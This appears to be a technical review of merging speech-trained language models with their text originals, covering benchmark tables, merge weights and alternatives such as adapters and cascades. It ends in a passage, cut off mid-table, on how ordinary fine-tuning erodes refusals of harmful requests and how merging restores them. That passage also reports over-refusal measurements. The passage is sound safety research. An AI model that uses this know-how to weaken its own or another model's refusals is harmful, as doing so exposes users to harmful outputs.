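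In practice, speech training from the base model still erased some behaviour the instruct model needs, such as producing the marker that ends an answer. Du and colleagues had to insert that marker at the end of 20% of the text passages in their training data. The merged model also sometimes failed to start reasoning because speech training had strengthened its tendency to continue text. The speech vector therefore carries some unlearning, though perhaps less than one learned from the instruct model.

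### The training format and the answers

Each sentence in the training data has a text section with its exact transcript and a speech section with tokens for how the speaker said it. A caption describing the delivery is placed before the text section with probability 0.3, placed after the speech section with probability 0.3, and omitted with probability 0.4. Captions placed first train the model to produce speech that matches a description, and captions placed last train it to describe the speech.

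Automatic tools estimate the speaker's pitch, speaking rate, stressed words, emotion and emotional intensity. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, then turns a random selection of these estimates, sometimes with the transcript, into a one-sentence caption. Most of the recordings are audiobooks with a single reader, so the team cut them into pieces of five to seven sentences and joined pieces from different books. This gives the model being trained some practice with the changes of speaker that occur in conversation.

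The speech tokens come from an existing system called ProsodyLM. For each word, it measures duration, median pitch, pitch range, pitch slope and energy, and rounds each to one of 512 levels. It also records the silences between words and the speaker's median pitch. "How are you" takes about 30 tokens in the speech section, far fewer than with ordinary speech tokens, but the tokens hold no information about timbre, voice quality or accent.

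SpeechCombine relies on an external speech recogniser to transcribe the user's speech, and the model receives the transcript together with the prosody tokens. It replies in Qwen3's usual chat format, alternating text sections with speech sections, and a synthesiser produces the sound. According to Du and colleagues, this works without any training on the format because the instruction vector already covers the chat format and the speech vector covers the pairs of text and speech.

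The merged model doesn't keep to this format reliably, so the team enforces it during generation, which they call format forcing. They block speech tokens while the model writes text, then raise the probability of starting a speech section. For long thinking, Qwen3's mode of reasoning at length before answering, they insert the opening marker and the word "Okay", then prevent the model from stopping for at least 160 tokens.

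### Text ability survives only in part

Du and colleagues compared SpeechCombine with three controls from the same Qwen3-8B family. The first is a cascade of Whisper and the unmodified instruct model. The second is the instruct model after pre-training on the same 30,000 hours of speech. The third is the base model after pre-training on that speech and then fine-tuning on about 10,000 hours of spoken instructions. The table gives percentage accuracy on spoken questions. OpenbookQA and MMSU are multiple-choice tests, GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, TruthfulEval checks for false or misleading answers, and MLC and MLCpro test reasoning.

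| Test | Cascade | Instruct model trained on speech | Base model, speech, then instructions | SpeechCombine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 83.29 | 78.46 | 80.21 | 86.59 |
| MMSU | 73.22 | 68.21 | 60.80 | 73.38 |
| GSM8k | 94.61 | 87.05 | 87.34 | 90.03 |
| TruthfulEval | 71.12 | 42.11 | 42.58 | 60.09 |
| MLC | 93.26 | 85.31 | 83.23 | 93.97 |
| MLCpro | 94.13 | 88.27 | 88.27 | 89.01 |

SpeechCombine beat both speech-trained controls on all six tests. On average, the cascade scored 84.9, SpeechCombine 82.2 and the instruct model trained on speech 74.9. By that measure, SpeechCombine avoided about 70% of the drop in score that speech training caused in the instruct model.

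SpeechCombine still loses some of the text model's abilities, and the losses are uneven. It trails the cascade by 11 points on TruthfulEval and by about five on both GSM8k and MLCpro. On MLCpro, it scored less than a point above the instruct model trained on speech. Its lead over the cascade on OpenbookQA is also small, at 15 questions if the test had 455, as the scores suggest. Du and colleagues' claim that the merge "successfully preserves" the text model's abilities holds for multiple-choice questions but is too strong for mathematics and truthfulness.

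The cascade is a useful comparison because both systems read a transcript instead of recognising words from sound, so transcription errors should hurt them about equally. The gap between them comes mainly from the speech vector, the prosody tokens in the prompt and the answer format.

Long thinking complicates the comparison with the controls. Without it, SpeechCombine's score on OpenbookQA fell from 86.59% to 64.83%, below the 78.46% of the instruct model trained on speech. Du and colleagues say that long thinking is the default in their experiments, but not whether the controls used it. If they didn't, the eight-point lead on OpenbookQA combines the benefits of the merge and of thinking. The team also wrote special prompts to get SpeechCombine's answers into the format the graders expected, which may have helped it a little.

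Compared with other speech models of similar size, SpeechCombine had the best score on OpenbookQA and MMSU and tied for the best on MLC. Fun-Audio-Chat scored higher on TruthfulEval and MLCpro.

### Hearing emphasis and speaking with emotion

The speech tests are harder for a model trained without speech instructions. Du and colleagues asked the model to identify a speaker's emotion, find stressed words, say a sentence with a given emotion and stress a given word. The emphasis columns show F1 scores from 0 to 100. The score for speaking with emotion combines a classifier's confidence in the intended emotion with the accuracy of the words.

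| Model | Recognising emotion | Detecting emphasis | Speaking with emotion | Producing emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 55.4 | 19.9 | 5.1 | 16.4 |
| Instruct model trained on speech | 47.2 | 2.5 | 24.2 | 9.9 |
| Base model, speech, then instructions | 48.9 | 2.6 | 24.2 | 20.7 |
| SpeechCombine | 52.7 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 31.4 |

SpeechCombine's most striking result is in emphasis detection, where it scored three times as high as the cascade. Fun-Audio-Chat, the best competing model of similar size, scored only 28.8. The speech vector came from continued pre-training without question answering, and the instruction vector came from text. Combining them produced an ability that neither kind of training had taught directly.

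SpeechCombine did worse on emotion recognition. The cascade scored higher even though it never hears the speaker's tone, presumably because the words often reveal the emotion. Du and colleagues suspect the training data are the cause, since only about 100 hours had emotion captions, compared with more than 15,000 hours with emphasis information. The scores also vary between evaluations, with both 52.70 and 50.75 reported for the same setting.

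SpeechCombine can use prosody but doesn't reliably do so on its own. When asked which word a speaker had stressed, it reasoned from the text about which word should be stressed and answered incorrectly. When the team made its reasoning begin with "Based on the prosody", it used the pitch and energy values and answered correctly. The team used this prefix for the emphasis test and acknowledges that it gives SpeechCombine a mild advantage over the baselines.

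The phrase probably explains only a small part of the lead, because SpeechCombine still scored 53.1 with long thinking off, which removes the reasoning section where the phrase would appear. Format forcing matters more, since the score fell to 27.7 when that was turned off too. Du and colleagues don't say whether the speech-trained controls also had format forcing, so some of the controls' near-zero scores might reflect poorly formed answers as well as a failure to hear emphasis.

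### What each ingredient contributes

The team removed one part at a time and repeated three of the tests.

| Version | OpenbookQA | Detecting emphasis | Speaking with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.59 | 60.84 | 45.42 |
| Long thinking off | 64.83 | 53.14 | 36.37 |
| Long thinking and format forcing off | 65.71 | 27.73 | 36.36 |
| No captions in training | 84.83 | 0.39 | 27.18 |
| No text sections in training | 83.95 | 0.40 | 35.69 |
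| No instruction vector, examples in the prompt instead | 71.68 | 40.38 | 15.34 |

In the last version, Du and colleagues left out the instruction vector and instead gave the speech-trained base model worked examples in the prompt. This version scored 15 points lower on OpenbookQA and lost about two thirds of its score for speaking with emotion, so the vector does help. But the base model with examples still beat the merged model with long thinking turned off on OpenbookQA, 71.68% to 64.83%. This suggests that on factual questions, much of the vector's benefit may come from transferring Qwen3's tendency to think before it answers.

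The speech-trained base model also detected emphasis fairly well without the instruction vector, scoring 40.4. Most of that ability therefore seems to come from speech pre-training, and the instruction vector makes it easier to use.

The two scores near 0.4 for emphasis detection could mean that the model failed almost completely without captions or text sections, or they could be fractions that the team forgot to convert, in which case the scores would be 39 and 40. Du and colleagues describe the drop only as significant, which fits either reading. Captions matter in both cases, because removing them also lowered the score for speaking with emotion by 18 points.

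### Olmo and Llama

Du and colleagues repeated the recipe on two other text models, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran the same three tests.

| Text model | OpenbookQA | Detecting emphasis | Speaking with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.59 | 60.84 | 45.42 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 72.52 | 32.32 | 21.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.85 | 33.02 | 32.34 |

They call this a successful generalisation and attribute the lower scores to weaker text models, except on Olmo's emotional speech, where the training loss on prosody tokens didn't settle properly. That explanation is reasonable, but they report no cascade for Olmo or Llama, so Llama's score of 62.85% could mean that the merge kept nearly all of its ability or lost a good deal of it. The speech results are easier to interpret, because both models detected emphasis better than the Qwen cascade, at 19.9. The recipe carries over to other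 model families, but how well it protects their text abilities is unknown.

The team that invented the method ran both replications. Other groups have tested the same arithmetic on text models, and their experiments are relevant to the dispute over the starting point.

### Base or instruct: the evidence

Du and colleagues cite *KnItLM*, an anonymous paper that ICLR 2026 rejected, for the claim that a base model makes a better partner for merging. That paper appears to have become *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026), which still has the old name in one table caption. Bhushan and colleagues teach a text model new documents by training a LoRA on the base model and adding it to the instruct model, scaled by a factor chosen on validation data. On questions about a technical manual, their version of Mistral-7B answered 73.8% correctly without the text in the prompt, compared with 53.7%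 for the original instruct model.

That result shows that a vector learned on the base model can work on the instruct model. It doesn't show that training the instruct model would have been worse, because none of the three baselines trains the instruct model on the documents themselves. Two fine-tune it on generated questions and answers, and the third is Chat Vector.

Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) ran that comparison in *RE-Adapt*. They trained both versions of three text models on news articles from 2020, using a variant of LoRA. They then added the instruction vector to the base version, with both the vector and the news training at half strength. The table shows how much of the correct answer appeared in the models' replies, on a scale of 0 to 100.

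| Model | Version | Questions about the news | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Untouched instruct | 33 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | Instruct trained on news | 38 | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | Base trained on news, plus instruction vector | 46 | 52 |
| Gemma 7B | Untouched instruct | 20 | 26 |
| Gemma 7B | Instruct trained on news | 31 | 26 |
| Gemma 7B | Base trained on news, plus instruction vector | 33 | 26 |
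| Mistral 7B | Untouched instruct | 29 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruct trained on news | 36 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | Base trained on news, plus instruction vector | 37 | 37 |

Starting from the base model gave clearly better results with Llama, and with Mistral on unrelated questions, but made little difference with Gemma. However, the models also differed in the strength of their news training, which was halved in the merged models but not in the instruct models. Simply scaling down the instruction vector, before any new training, also improved Llama 3 on the unrelated questions. So some of the merged model's lead comes from the scaling and not from the starting point.

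Two other comparisons avoid most of this problem. Chat Vector's experiment used the chat vector at full strength and didn't scale down the Chinese training in either route, and the base model still scored about a point higher. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports a similar result for Llama 3 8B. The base model with the instruction difference added beat the further-trained instruct model by an average of 4 points after 500 million new tokens and 5 points after a billion. For text, the evidence favours the base model fairly consistently, though the gains are usually modest.

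The evidence for speech comes from one control in one paper, and that control kept all of its speech training, while SpeechCombine kept 85%. This difference in scaling can't explain the gap on speech tasks, because SpeechCombine with λ = 1 still scored 60.5 on emphasis detection and 43.2 on speaking with emotion, compared with the control's 2.5 and 24.2. It could explain some of the gap on text tasks. Under the quadratic approximation, averaging the control with the instruct model at α = 0.85 would remove about 28% of its text loss, while SpeechCombine avoided about 70%. This suggests that the starting point matters apart from scaling, although benchmark scores don't follow the approximation closely. Du and colleagues could test this directly with their existing checkpoint, without new training.

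Starting from the base model has its own weakness, because the vector is added to weights it never trained with. Bhushan and colleagues reduced this mismatch by giving the base model the instruct model's embeddings during training. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 73.1% to 79.3% when the search system failed to find the right passage in the manual, and raised a much smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 11.8% to 25.4% when it answered from memory. Replacing only the 50 embeddings that differed most worked about as well as replacing all of them. Such embeddings often belong to the markers of the chat format, the tokens that SpeechCombine tended to forget, so the same swap might make SpeechCombine less dependent on format forcing.

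The recipe also needs a base model, and Bhushan and colleagues point out that developers release most open-weight models only in instruct form. The recipe cannot repair a finished speech model that started from the instruct version. Adding the instruction vector to that model would apply the instruction tuning a second time, on top of whatever had survived the speech training, so the developer would have to repeat the speech training from the base model.

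## How much speech ability a merge costs

A merge that moves a speech model back toward its text original gives up some of what speech training taught it. The simplest price for this is

cost = speech points lost / text points regained

A merge that loses 4 points on a speech test and gains 8 on a text test loses 0.5 speech points for each text point gained. If both scores rise, this ratio is negative.

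The quadratic one-weight example shows how the cost should behave in the simplest case, with shares of the total change in place of points. At merge weight α, the merge gives back (1 − α)² of the speech gain and removes 1 − α² of the text loss, so

cost = (1 − α)² / (1 − α²) = (1 − α) / (1 + α)

The merge loses an average of 0.11 units of speech ability per unit of text ability recovered at α = 0.8, and 0.33 at α = 0.5. Lowering α slightly further always loses speech ability at a higher rate than this average. That rate is (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 at α = 0.8, 1 at α = 0.5 and 4 at α = 0.2. A developer who values both abilities equally should therefore stop at α = 0.5.

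Real merges can lose far more speech ability for each point of text ability they gain. In Hsiao and colleagues' replay-trained model, the linear merge gained 1.8 points on written questions and lost 7.8 points on spoken answers, a ratio of 4.3, although it changed the weights by only a few per cent.

### When the ratio misleads

The number of spoken points lost for each written point gained depends on how much speech ability the model had before merging. Without replay, Hsiao and colleagues' model answered only 8.0% of LLaMA-Questions correctly in speech. The linear merge lowered that to 7.7% and raised the written score by 5 points, a ratio of 0.06. On the replay-trained model, the same recipe lost 12 spoken points and gained 1.7 written ones, a ratio of 7. The first ratio is about a hundred times lower only because that model could barely answer in speech to begin with.

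Points on different scales are also hard to compare. A rise in word errors from 2% to 3% is one point, but it means 50% more errors in the transcripts. Guessing would score 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, while an F1 score of 25 for finding stressed words would beat six of the nine published speech models that Du and colleagues tested. Dividing each change by the whole gap, as in the one-weight example, removes the units, but it requires the text original's score on the same test, which many papers omit.

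Speech training can lower a model's score on one text test and raise it on another. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) compares a speech model called C-Gate with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the text model behind it. Speech training lowered the IFEval score by 12.01 points but raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, by 2.26 points. Merging C-Gate with the original would probably recover some of the IFEval loss and undo some of the HellaSwag gain. Because HellaSwag shows no text loss to recover, a ratio between speech ability lost and text ability regained has no useful meaning on that test.

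Speech tests that ask factual questions measure knowledge as well as hearing, so protecting text ability can raise scores on them. *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* compares ways of training Llama 3.1 8B to understand speech. The model scored 55.7% on written WebQuestions and 38.7% on spoken ones after full fine-tuning, 57.6% and 39.6% with lower learning rates for the layers that matter most to text, and 56.7% and 42.9% with LoRA. Merging could have the same effect as these training methods. In the animal-sound model, accuracy on the two-name prompt rose as α fell to about 0.7, because the prompt tests both hearing and instruction following.

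### SpeechCombine at nine settings

SpeechCombine multiplies a speech vector by λ and adds it to an instruct model. Lowering λ therefore moves the merged model toward the text original, as lowering α does in an average. Du and colleagues give scores for nine values of λ. Dashes mark scores that their tables don't include.

| λ | OpenbookQA | MLCpro | MMSU | Recognising emotion | Detecting emphasis | Speaking with emotion | Producing emphasis |
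|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 89.89 | 90.10 | 77.78 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.65 | 88.35 | 91.57 | 76.41 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.70 | 88.13 | 89.37 | 76.64 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.75 | 87.03 | 93.04 | 76.35 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.80 | 86.81 | 90.84 | 74.26 | 62.04 | 55.79 | 37.91 | 27.17 |
| 0.85 | 86.59 | 89.01 | 73.38 | 50.75 | 60.84 | 45.42 | 31.68 |
| 0.90 | – | – | – | 50.99 | 64.57 | 41.95 | 32.19 |
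| 0.95 | – | – | – | 37.76 | 60.47 | 43.50 | 32.72 |
| 1.00 | – | – | – | 29.87 | 60.47 | 43.22 | 30.23 |

The OpenbookQA score falls at every step between 0.60 and 0.80, from 89.89% to 86.81%, a drop of 14 questions if the test has 455. MMSU falls by 3.5 points over the same range, despite a tiny rise at 0.70. MLCpro shows no trend, moving by up to 3.7 points between neighbouring values and peaking at 0.75.

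The emphasis detection score rises from 55.79 to 64.57 as the weight on the speech vector increases from 0.80 to 0.90, then drops to 60.47 at 0.95 and 1.00. The model finds 70.93% of the stressed words at all three of these higher weights, but above 0.90 it also names more words that the speaker didn't stress. Precision, recall and F1 at 0.95 and 1.00 are identical to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. Scores for speaking with emotion peak at 0.85 and those for producing emphasis peak at 0.95, so adding more of the speech vector doesn't always improve speech ability.

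Emotion recognition instead falls, from 62.04% at λ = 0.80 to 50.99% at 0.90 and 29.87% at full strength. This test may depend more on text ability than on hearing, since the cascade, which works from a transcript alone, beats the merged model at every λ from 0.85 up. The benchmark also uses a language model to grade free-form replies, so a model that has lost some of its ability to follow instructions could fail even if it detected the emotion.

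Only λ = 0.80 and λ = 0.85 have both text and speech scores, so speech losses can be compared with text gains only between these two settings. Lowering λ from 0.85 to 0.80 raises OpenbookQA by 0.22 points, which is one question, and lowers emphasis detection by 5.05 points. Emphasis detection therefore loses 23 points for each point gained on OpenbookQA. It loses 2.8 points for each point gained on MLCpro, which rises by 1.83 points. Emotion recognition rises by 11 points, so its ratio of speech loss to OpenbookQA gain is −51.

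Longer ranges give a steadier estimate. OpenbookQA falls by about 0.66 points for each step of 0.05 between 0.60 and 0.85, and emphasis detection rises by about 4.4 points per step between 0.80 and 0.90. At these rates, recovering one point of OpenbookQA means losing about 7 points of emphasis detection. This assumes that OpenbookQA keeps falling at the same rate up to 0.90, where the tables have no text scores.

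Du and colleagues say that below 0.60 the model no longer recognises the speech sections in its prompt, but they give no speech scores below 0.80, so speech ability could decline gradually down to 0.60 or collapse just below 0.80. The sweep also leaves out GSM8k and TruthfulEval, where SpeechCombine trailed the cascade, and none of its text scores come from written questions alone.

The baseline for "regained" ability is also unclear. Du and colleagues treat the cascade as the case where λ is zero. It scored 83.29% on OpenbookQA, 6.6 points less than the merged model at λ = 0.60. The extra points can't be recovered ability if the text original never had them. The gap more likely arose because the cascade ran without SpeechCombine's special prompts or long thinking.

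Du and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.6 and 0.85 for text-oriented uses and between 0.8 and 1 for speech understanding and generation. The second range is hard to justify for emotion recognition, which loses half its score within it. For the other three speech tests, 0.85 to 0.90 looks like a reasonable compromise.

### Why speaking may suffer more than listening

Hsiao and colleagues' merges reduced performance on spoken answers by about half and on written answers to spoken questions by about a fifth. SpeechCombine shows a weaker version of the same pattern, in which producing speech suffers more than understanding it. Lowering λ from 0.85 to 0.80 reduces its score by 8% for detecting emphasis, 14% for producing emphasis and 17% for speaking with emotion. This compares only two settings of one model, so it is weak evidence.

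One plausible cause of the speech loss is a mismatch between the merged backbone and the parts that produce sound. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes LFM2-Audio, a speech model whose backbone outputs one vector at each step. For text, that vector directly determines the next token. For speech, it goes to a separate audio network that chooses the sound codes. A merge shifts the vector in both cases. The text head was used with the text original's vectors before speech tuning, so the merge moves its input back toward those vectors. The audio network was trained only on the speech-tuned backbone's vectors. Similarly, in models with an expanded vocabulary, the embedding and output rows for speech tokens were trained only with the speech-tuned backbone. This explanation is an inference from the architecture, and separating it from other causes would take a test that merges the backbone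 and retrains only the audio parts.

A second likely cause is that errors build up over a long sequence. At typical rates of 25 speech tokens and 3 text tokens a second, a ten-second answer takes 250 speech tokens or 30 text tokens. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, about 78% of spoken answers and 97% of written answers would be intact. If a merge doubled that chance to 0.2%, the figures would fall to 61% and 94%, a loss of 17 points in speech and 3 in writing. Real errors aren't independent, and listeners can forgive many of them, so the example only shows the direction of the effect. This affects listening less because the model receives the speech tokens from a recording instead of generating them.

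### Where in the network speech is processed

Studies of individual layers offer some support for the idea that the ability to speak is easily damaged. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models trained on sequences that switch between speech and text tokens. They used the "logit lens", which applies the output head to each layer's hidden states to see which token that layer would predict. In a speech model built on Llama 3.2 3B, speech tokens dominate in layers 0 to 2, text tokens in layers 2 to 25, and speech tokens again in layers 26 to 28. With written input, text tokens dominate in every layer.

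The middle layers also contain the spoken words. For 62% of words in Sternberg and colleagues' test prompts, the correct text token was among the ten most likely tokens in at least one layer, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe. The figure was below 6% for models that started from random weights, models that never saw mixed sequences, and a model in which mixed sequences made up five sixths of the training data.

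If the middle layers work in text, a merge may do them little harm, because it moves them toward a model that also works in text. The text original has no equivalent of the first layers, which turn sound into something like text, or the last layers, which turn it back into sound. A model that writes its answer needs only the first conversion, while a model that speaks its answer needs both. This would explain the larger loss in speech, but it is an inference, because Sternberg and colleagues didn't merge any models. Also, the logit lens shows what information a layer contains, which may differ from what the model uses.

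Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* that late layers matter for listening too. They gave speech models the same questions in speech and in writing. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the two versions produced similar states in the middle layers. Over the last six of Qwen2.5-Omni's 28 layers, they differed in how strongly the model favoured the correct answer. Of 1,000 reasoning questions, the model answered 233 correctly only in writing and 107 correctly only in speech. In both groups, the correct answer had a larger lead in the version the model got right. Because Hsu and colleagues first sorted the questions by outcome, the result shows where the difference appears but not what causes it.

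Shifting and rescaling the speech states to match the average and spread of text states lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 46.8% at the input layer, but only to 61.2% at the last layer. Making speech look more like text is therefore most harmful at the start of the network, at least for a model that answers in writing. This is only an analogy for merging, which changes weights instead of states.

These findings suggest giving each block its own merge weight, with the middle blocks close to the text original and the blocks at both ends close to the speech-tuned model. But restoring text ability may also require changing the last few layers, which a speaking model needs for sound. The parameter-importance study estimated how much each parameter matters for text by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss. In both the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, speech training reduced the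 relative importance of the middle layers and the last few layers. No speech merge discussed so far has tried a separate merge weight for each block.

A model that only has to understand speech can be designed to avoid this conflict. *AuRA* (2026) trains LoRA only in the first layers of a text model, aiming to convert sound early and leave higher-level reasoning untouched. The deeper layers are frozen, so they need no merging.

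### Adding layers that developers can remove

Yano and colleagues avoided merging by adding removable speech layers to SmolLM2, a method they call multimodal depth up-scaling. They increased the number of layers by a quarter. The new layers' output projections started at zero, so the layers initially passed their input on unchanged and the expanded model behaved exactly like the text model. Training changed only the new layers and the new speech-token embeddings. The results below are for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the added layers active. Word error rates are for two parts of LibriSpeech, one with clean recordings and one with harder ones.

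| Method | Word errors, clean (%) | Word errors, harder (%) | Average on eight text tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched text model | – | – | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.3 | 5.6 | 36.5 |
| LoRA | 3.2 | 7.1 | 33.4 |
| New layers throughout | 2.4 | 5.5 | 60.8 |
| New layers in the half nearest the output | 2.9 | 6.3 | 66.4 |
| New layers in the half nearest the input | 2.9 | 6.3 | 58.5 |
| New speech-specific layers throughout | 2.3 | 5.3 | 62.3 |

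The speech-specific layers add a convolution branch that picks up short sound patterns, and they apply it only to speech tokens. With these layers, the model recognised speech as well as it did after full fine-tuning and kept most of its text ability.

The position of the layers also involves a trade-off. Placing standard layers near the output regained 5.6 more text points than spreading them throughout, but raised the word error rate on clean recordings by 0.5 points. That is only 0.09 points of word error rate per text point regained, but it means about a fifth more transcription errors. Placing the layers near the input gave equally good speech recognition but damaged text ability much more, perhaps because every later layer has to work with the changed states.

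The model fully recovers its original text ability only when the added layers are off, but it needs them to process speech, so it still answers spoken questions with weakened text ability. Yano and colleagues show that the model can translate, simplify and summarise a spoken sentence with the layers on, but they give only a few examples and no scores. They trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, only on speech recognition, and none of the models produces speech.

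### Switching the adapter off for written questions

A developer who trains speech only through LoRA can switch the adapter off whenever the input is text, so the adapter cannot harm answers to written questions. This is equivalent to merging at α = 0 for written questions and α = 1 for spoken ones. For the SmolLM2 model above, switching LoRA off should restore all the lost text ability, because the frozen weights never changed.

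*Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM model that works this way in two passes. If a prompt includes audio, the model switches on its speech encoder, adapter and LoRA weights and writes a transcript or translation. It can then pass that text and the earlier conversation to the same text model with LoRA off. Only one copy of the text model has to be in memory, but each spoken question needs two rounds of generation. Reusing earlier attention calculations can reduce the delay.

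The second pass receives only text, so it misses the speaker's tone, a problem Saon and colleagues leave for future work. Granite-speech also outputs only text, so it needs a separate synthesiser to speak.

Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal also keeps its text model frozen and has separate LoRA adapters for different kinds of input (*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, 2025). In any such model, switching the adapters off protects the model's handling of written input. It doesn't protect answers given with an adapter on, and it can't undo changes to weights that the developers trained in full.

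### Passing a transcript to a text model

A cascade with a separate recogniser never changes the text model at all. How well it does depends on the task. Hsu and colleagues compared three ways of asking Qwen2.5-Omni a question, with the cascade passing its transcript to the same model instead of an untouched one:

| Input | SpeechMMLU (knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Original written question | 73.5 | 72.7 |
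| Speech | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Transcript of the speech | 59.2 | 67.4 |

Using a transcript instead of direct speech raised scores by 7.5 points on reasoning and lowered them by 11 points on knowledge. Hsu and colleagues point out that transcription changes the layout of the prompt as well as introducing errors, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. On one type of reasoning question, which asks the model to follow a chain of people telling the truth or lying, accuracy fell from 89.6% in writing to 52.0% in direct speech. For such questions, transcription may help more than any change to the weights.

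A cascade is weakest when the answer depends on sound. On a set of 2,420 questions that include stress, intonation and background audio, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the audio than with text alone, though some of that lead came from how it formatted its answers.

### When a merge is still worth making

A merge is rarely the best choice for written questions, because a developer can send them to the text original and keep the speech model for audio. Where memory allows, this recovers all of the lost text ability without reducing speech ability. Together, two models with 8 billion parameters each take about 32 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, twice as much as one. A merge makes sense here only if a single set of weights has to handle both text and audio.

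Merging is more useful when one request needs both hearing and text ability, such as a question about which word a speaker stressed or a two-part question about a bird call. With the adapter or the added layers switched off, the model can't process audio, and a transcript doesn't preserve the sound. Merging keeps some of both abilities. At λ = 0.80, SpeechCombine scored 55.8 on detecting emphasis, compared with 19.9 for the cascade, and it also scored higher than the cascade on OpenbookQA.

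If speech training used only LoRA, the developer could change the merge weight for each request, using zero for written questions, 0.6 to 0.8 for spoken questions about facts, and 0.85 to 0.9 for questions about tone. Du and colleagues tested each of these as a fixed setting, so their scores should carry over. A conversation that mixes these requests might not work as well, because the model would have to continue from answers it wrote at a different setting.

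Merging is also the only one of these options that can improve spoken answers from a finished model whose developers changed all its weights. It is most promising if the model replies in text, or if a separate synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Merging is much riskier for a model that generates its own speech tokens, and developers with the training data would do better to train the merged model further, as Alibaba does, so that its audio parts can adapt.

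## Restoring refusals by merging in text models

Speech training might also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and most of the evidence on restoring refusals by merging comes from text-only models. In the typical experiment, researchers fine-tune an instruct model on a new task, find that it now answers more harmful requests, and edit its weights to bring the refusals back. One repair averages the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original instruct model, and another adds a safety vector. Both usually cut harmful answers sharply, but some versions remove much of what the model learned from fine-tuning. The studies' main results don't show whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests.

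### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 9,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Before this training, the model gave no harmful answers to the 520 requests in AdvBench. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to 30.1% of them, even though the researchers had chosen data they considered harmless. The damage varied with the training data and the model. Training the same model on programming tasks raised the rate to only 2.3%, and training the smaller Gemma-2-2B on the medical conversations raised it from 0.6% to 1.4%.

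One explanation is that refusing depends largely on the first few words of the answer. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that begins cooperatively usually helps. Training on thousands of cooperative answers can make the model more likely to begin cooperatively for every request, including harmful ones.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a mathematical account of this. They show that a change in a token's probability generally affects the outcome more the earlier the token comes in the answer. They also split the effect of a training step into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model itself. In the simplest version of their formula,

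rebound = −a × R + (1 − a) × H

where a is the probability of a safe answer, and R and H measure how uniform the safe and the harmful answers are, from near 0 (many different wordings) to 1 (always the same). A negative rebound pushes the model towards harmful answers. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the time, and its harmful answers vary (H = 0.1). If it nearly always refuses in the same words (R = 0.9), the rebound is −0.85. If its refusals vary as much as its harmful answers do (R = 0.1), the rebound is only −0.09. A model trained to repeat one stock refusal should therefore lose it more easily.

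The ability to refuse often survives fine-tuning in the model's weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes versions of Llama 3.1 8B that gave many harmful answers after training on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Adding a fixed prefix, without changing any weights, cut the harmful-response rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The prefix contains no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept its own. This makes it more plausible that a small change to the weights can restore refusals.

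### Measuring harmful answers and needless refusals

The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer:

harmful-response rate = harmful answers / answers the judge could rate

Papers also call it the attack success rate or the unsafety score. The judge is usually another model. Farn and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that decides whether the request was harmful, whether the model refused, and whether the answer was harmful. A reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful, for example when it is nonsense.

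A model that refuses everything has a harmful-response rate of zero, so a useful evaluation must also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. XSTest, a common benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained to give a fixed refusal declined 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones. One defence tested in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) had a much worse trade-off. It reduced the harmful-response rate to 5.5%, but its over-refusal rate was 76.0%.

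Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers detect refusals. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes little compute, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) found that phrase matching and WildGuard gave different refusal rates for the same answers, and that a drop in stock openings can make the drop in refusals look larger than it is.

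### Averaging with the aligned original

Farn and colleagues use the same interpolation as a speech merge:

merged = α × fine-tuned + (1 − α) × aligned original

The researchers tested values of the merging weight α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best task score on validation data, without using any safety data. They trained with LoRA, so each merge was equivalent to lowering the LoRA scale.

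The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. Harmful-answer rates are percentages on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. The medical and tool-use scores measure similarity to reference answers, rescaled to 0–100.

| Task | Original's task score | Fine-tuned | Merged | Original's harmful answers | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
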